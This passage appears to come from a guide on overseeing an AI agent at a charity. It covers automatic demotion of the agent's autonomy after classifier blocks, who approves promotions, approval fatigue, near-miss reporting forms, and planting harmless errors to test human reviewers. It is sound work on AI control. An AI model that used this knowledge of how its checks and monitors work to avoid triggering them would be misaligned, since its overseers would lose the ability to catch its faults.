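Ordinary software outside the agent should apply the first rule, since the bank and the mail program already record their refusals. Claude Code similarly goes back to asking the user after its classifier blocks several actions. The charity can make demotion automatic because a false alarm means only a few hours of manual work, whereas a meeting to discuss a real fault might come too late. A person who does not benefit from the agent's work should always have to approve a promotion.

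If demotion means that every action needs approval, approval fatigue returns. The charity should therefore reduce the agent's workload at the same time, for example by pausing receipts. Messages about people in difficulty must not wait in a queue, so the duty worker should read the inbox directly until the agent has passed its tests.

Staff also need a simple way to report near misses, such as a draft reply caught before it went to the wrong family. They could use a short form to record what the agent tried to do, what stopped it, which version was running and what the charity will change. A report should not automatically lower the agent's tier, because staff who depend on the agent would then have a reason not to file one. The office manager can still pause an action after reading a report. A review committee shared by several charities could collect the forms and warn every charity in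 the group.

An empty log is weak evidence of safety, since staff may have stopped looking. The office manager could occasionally plant a harmless error in a draft, such as the wrong opening hours, to see whether the person who releases the email notices. If not, the charity should treat that as a near miss too and reconsider how much it relies on that person's approval.
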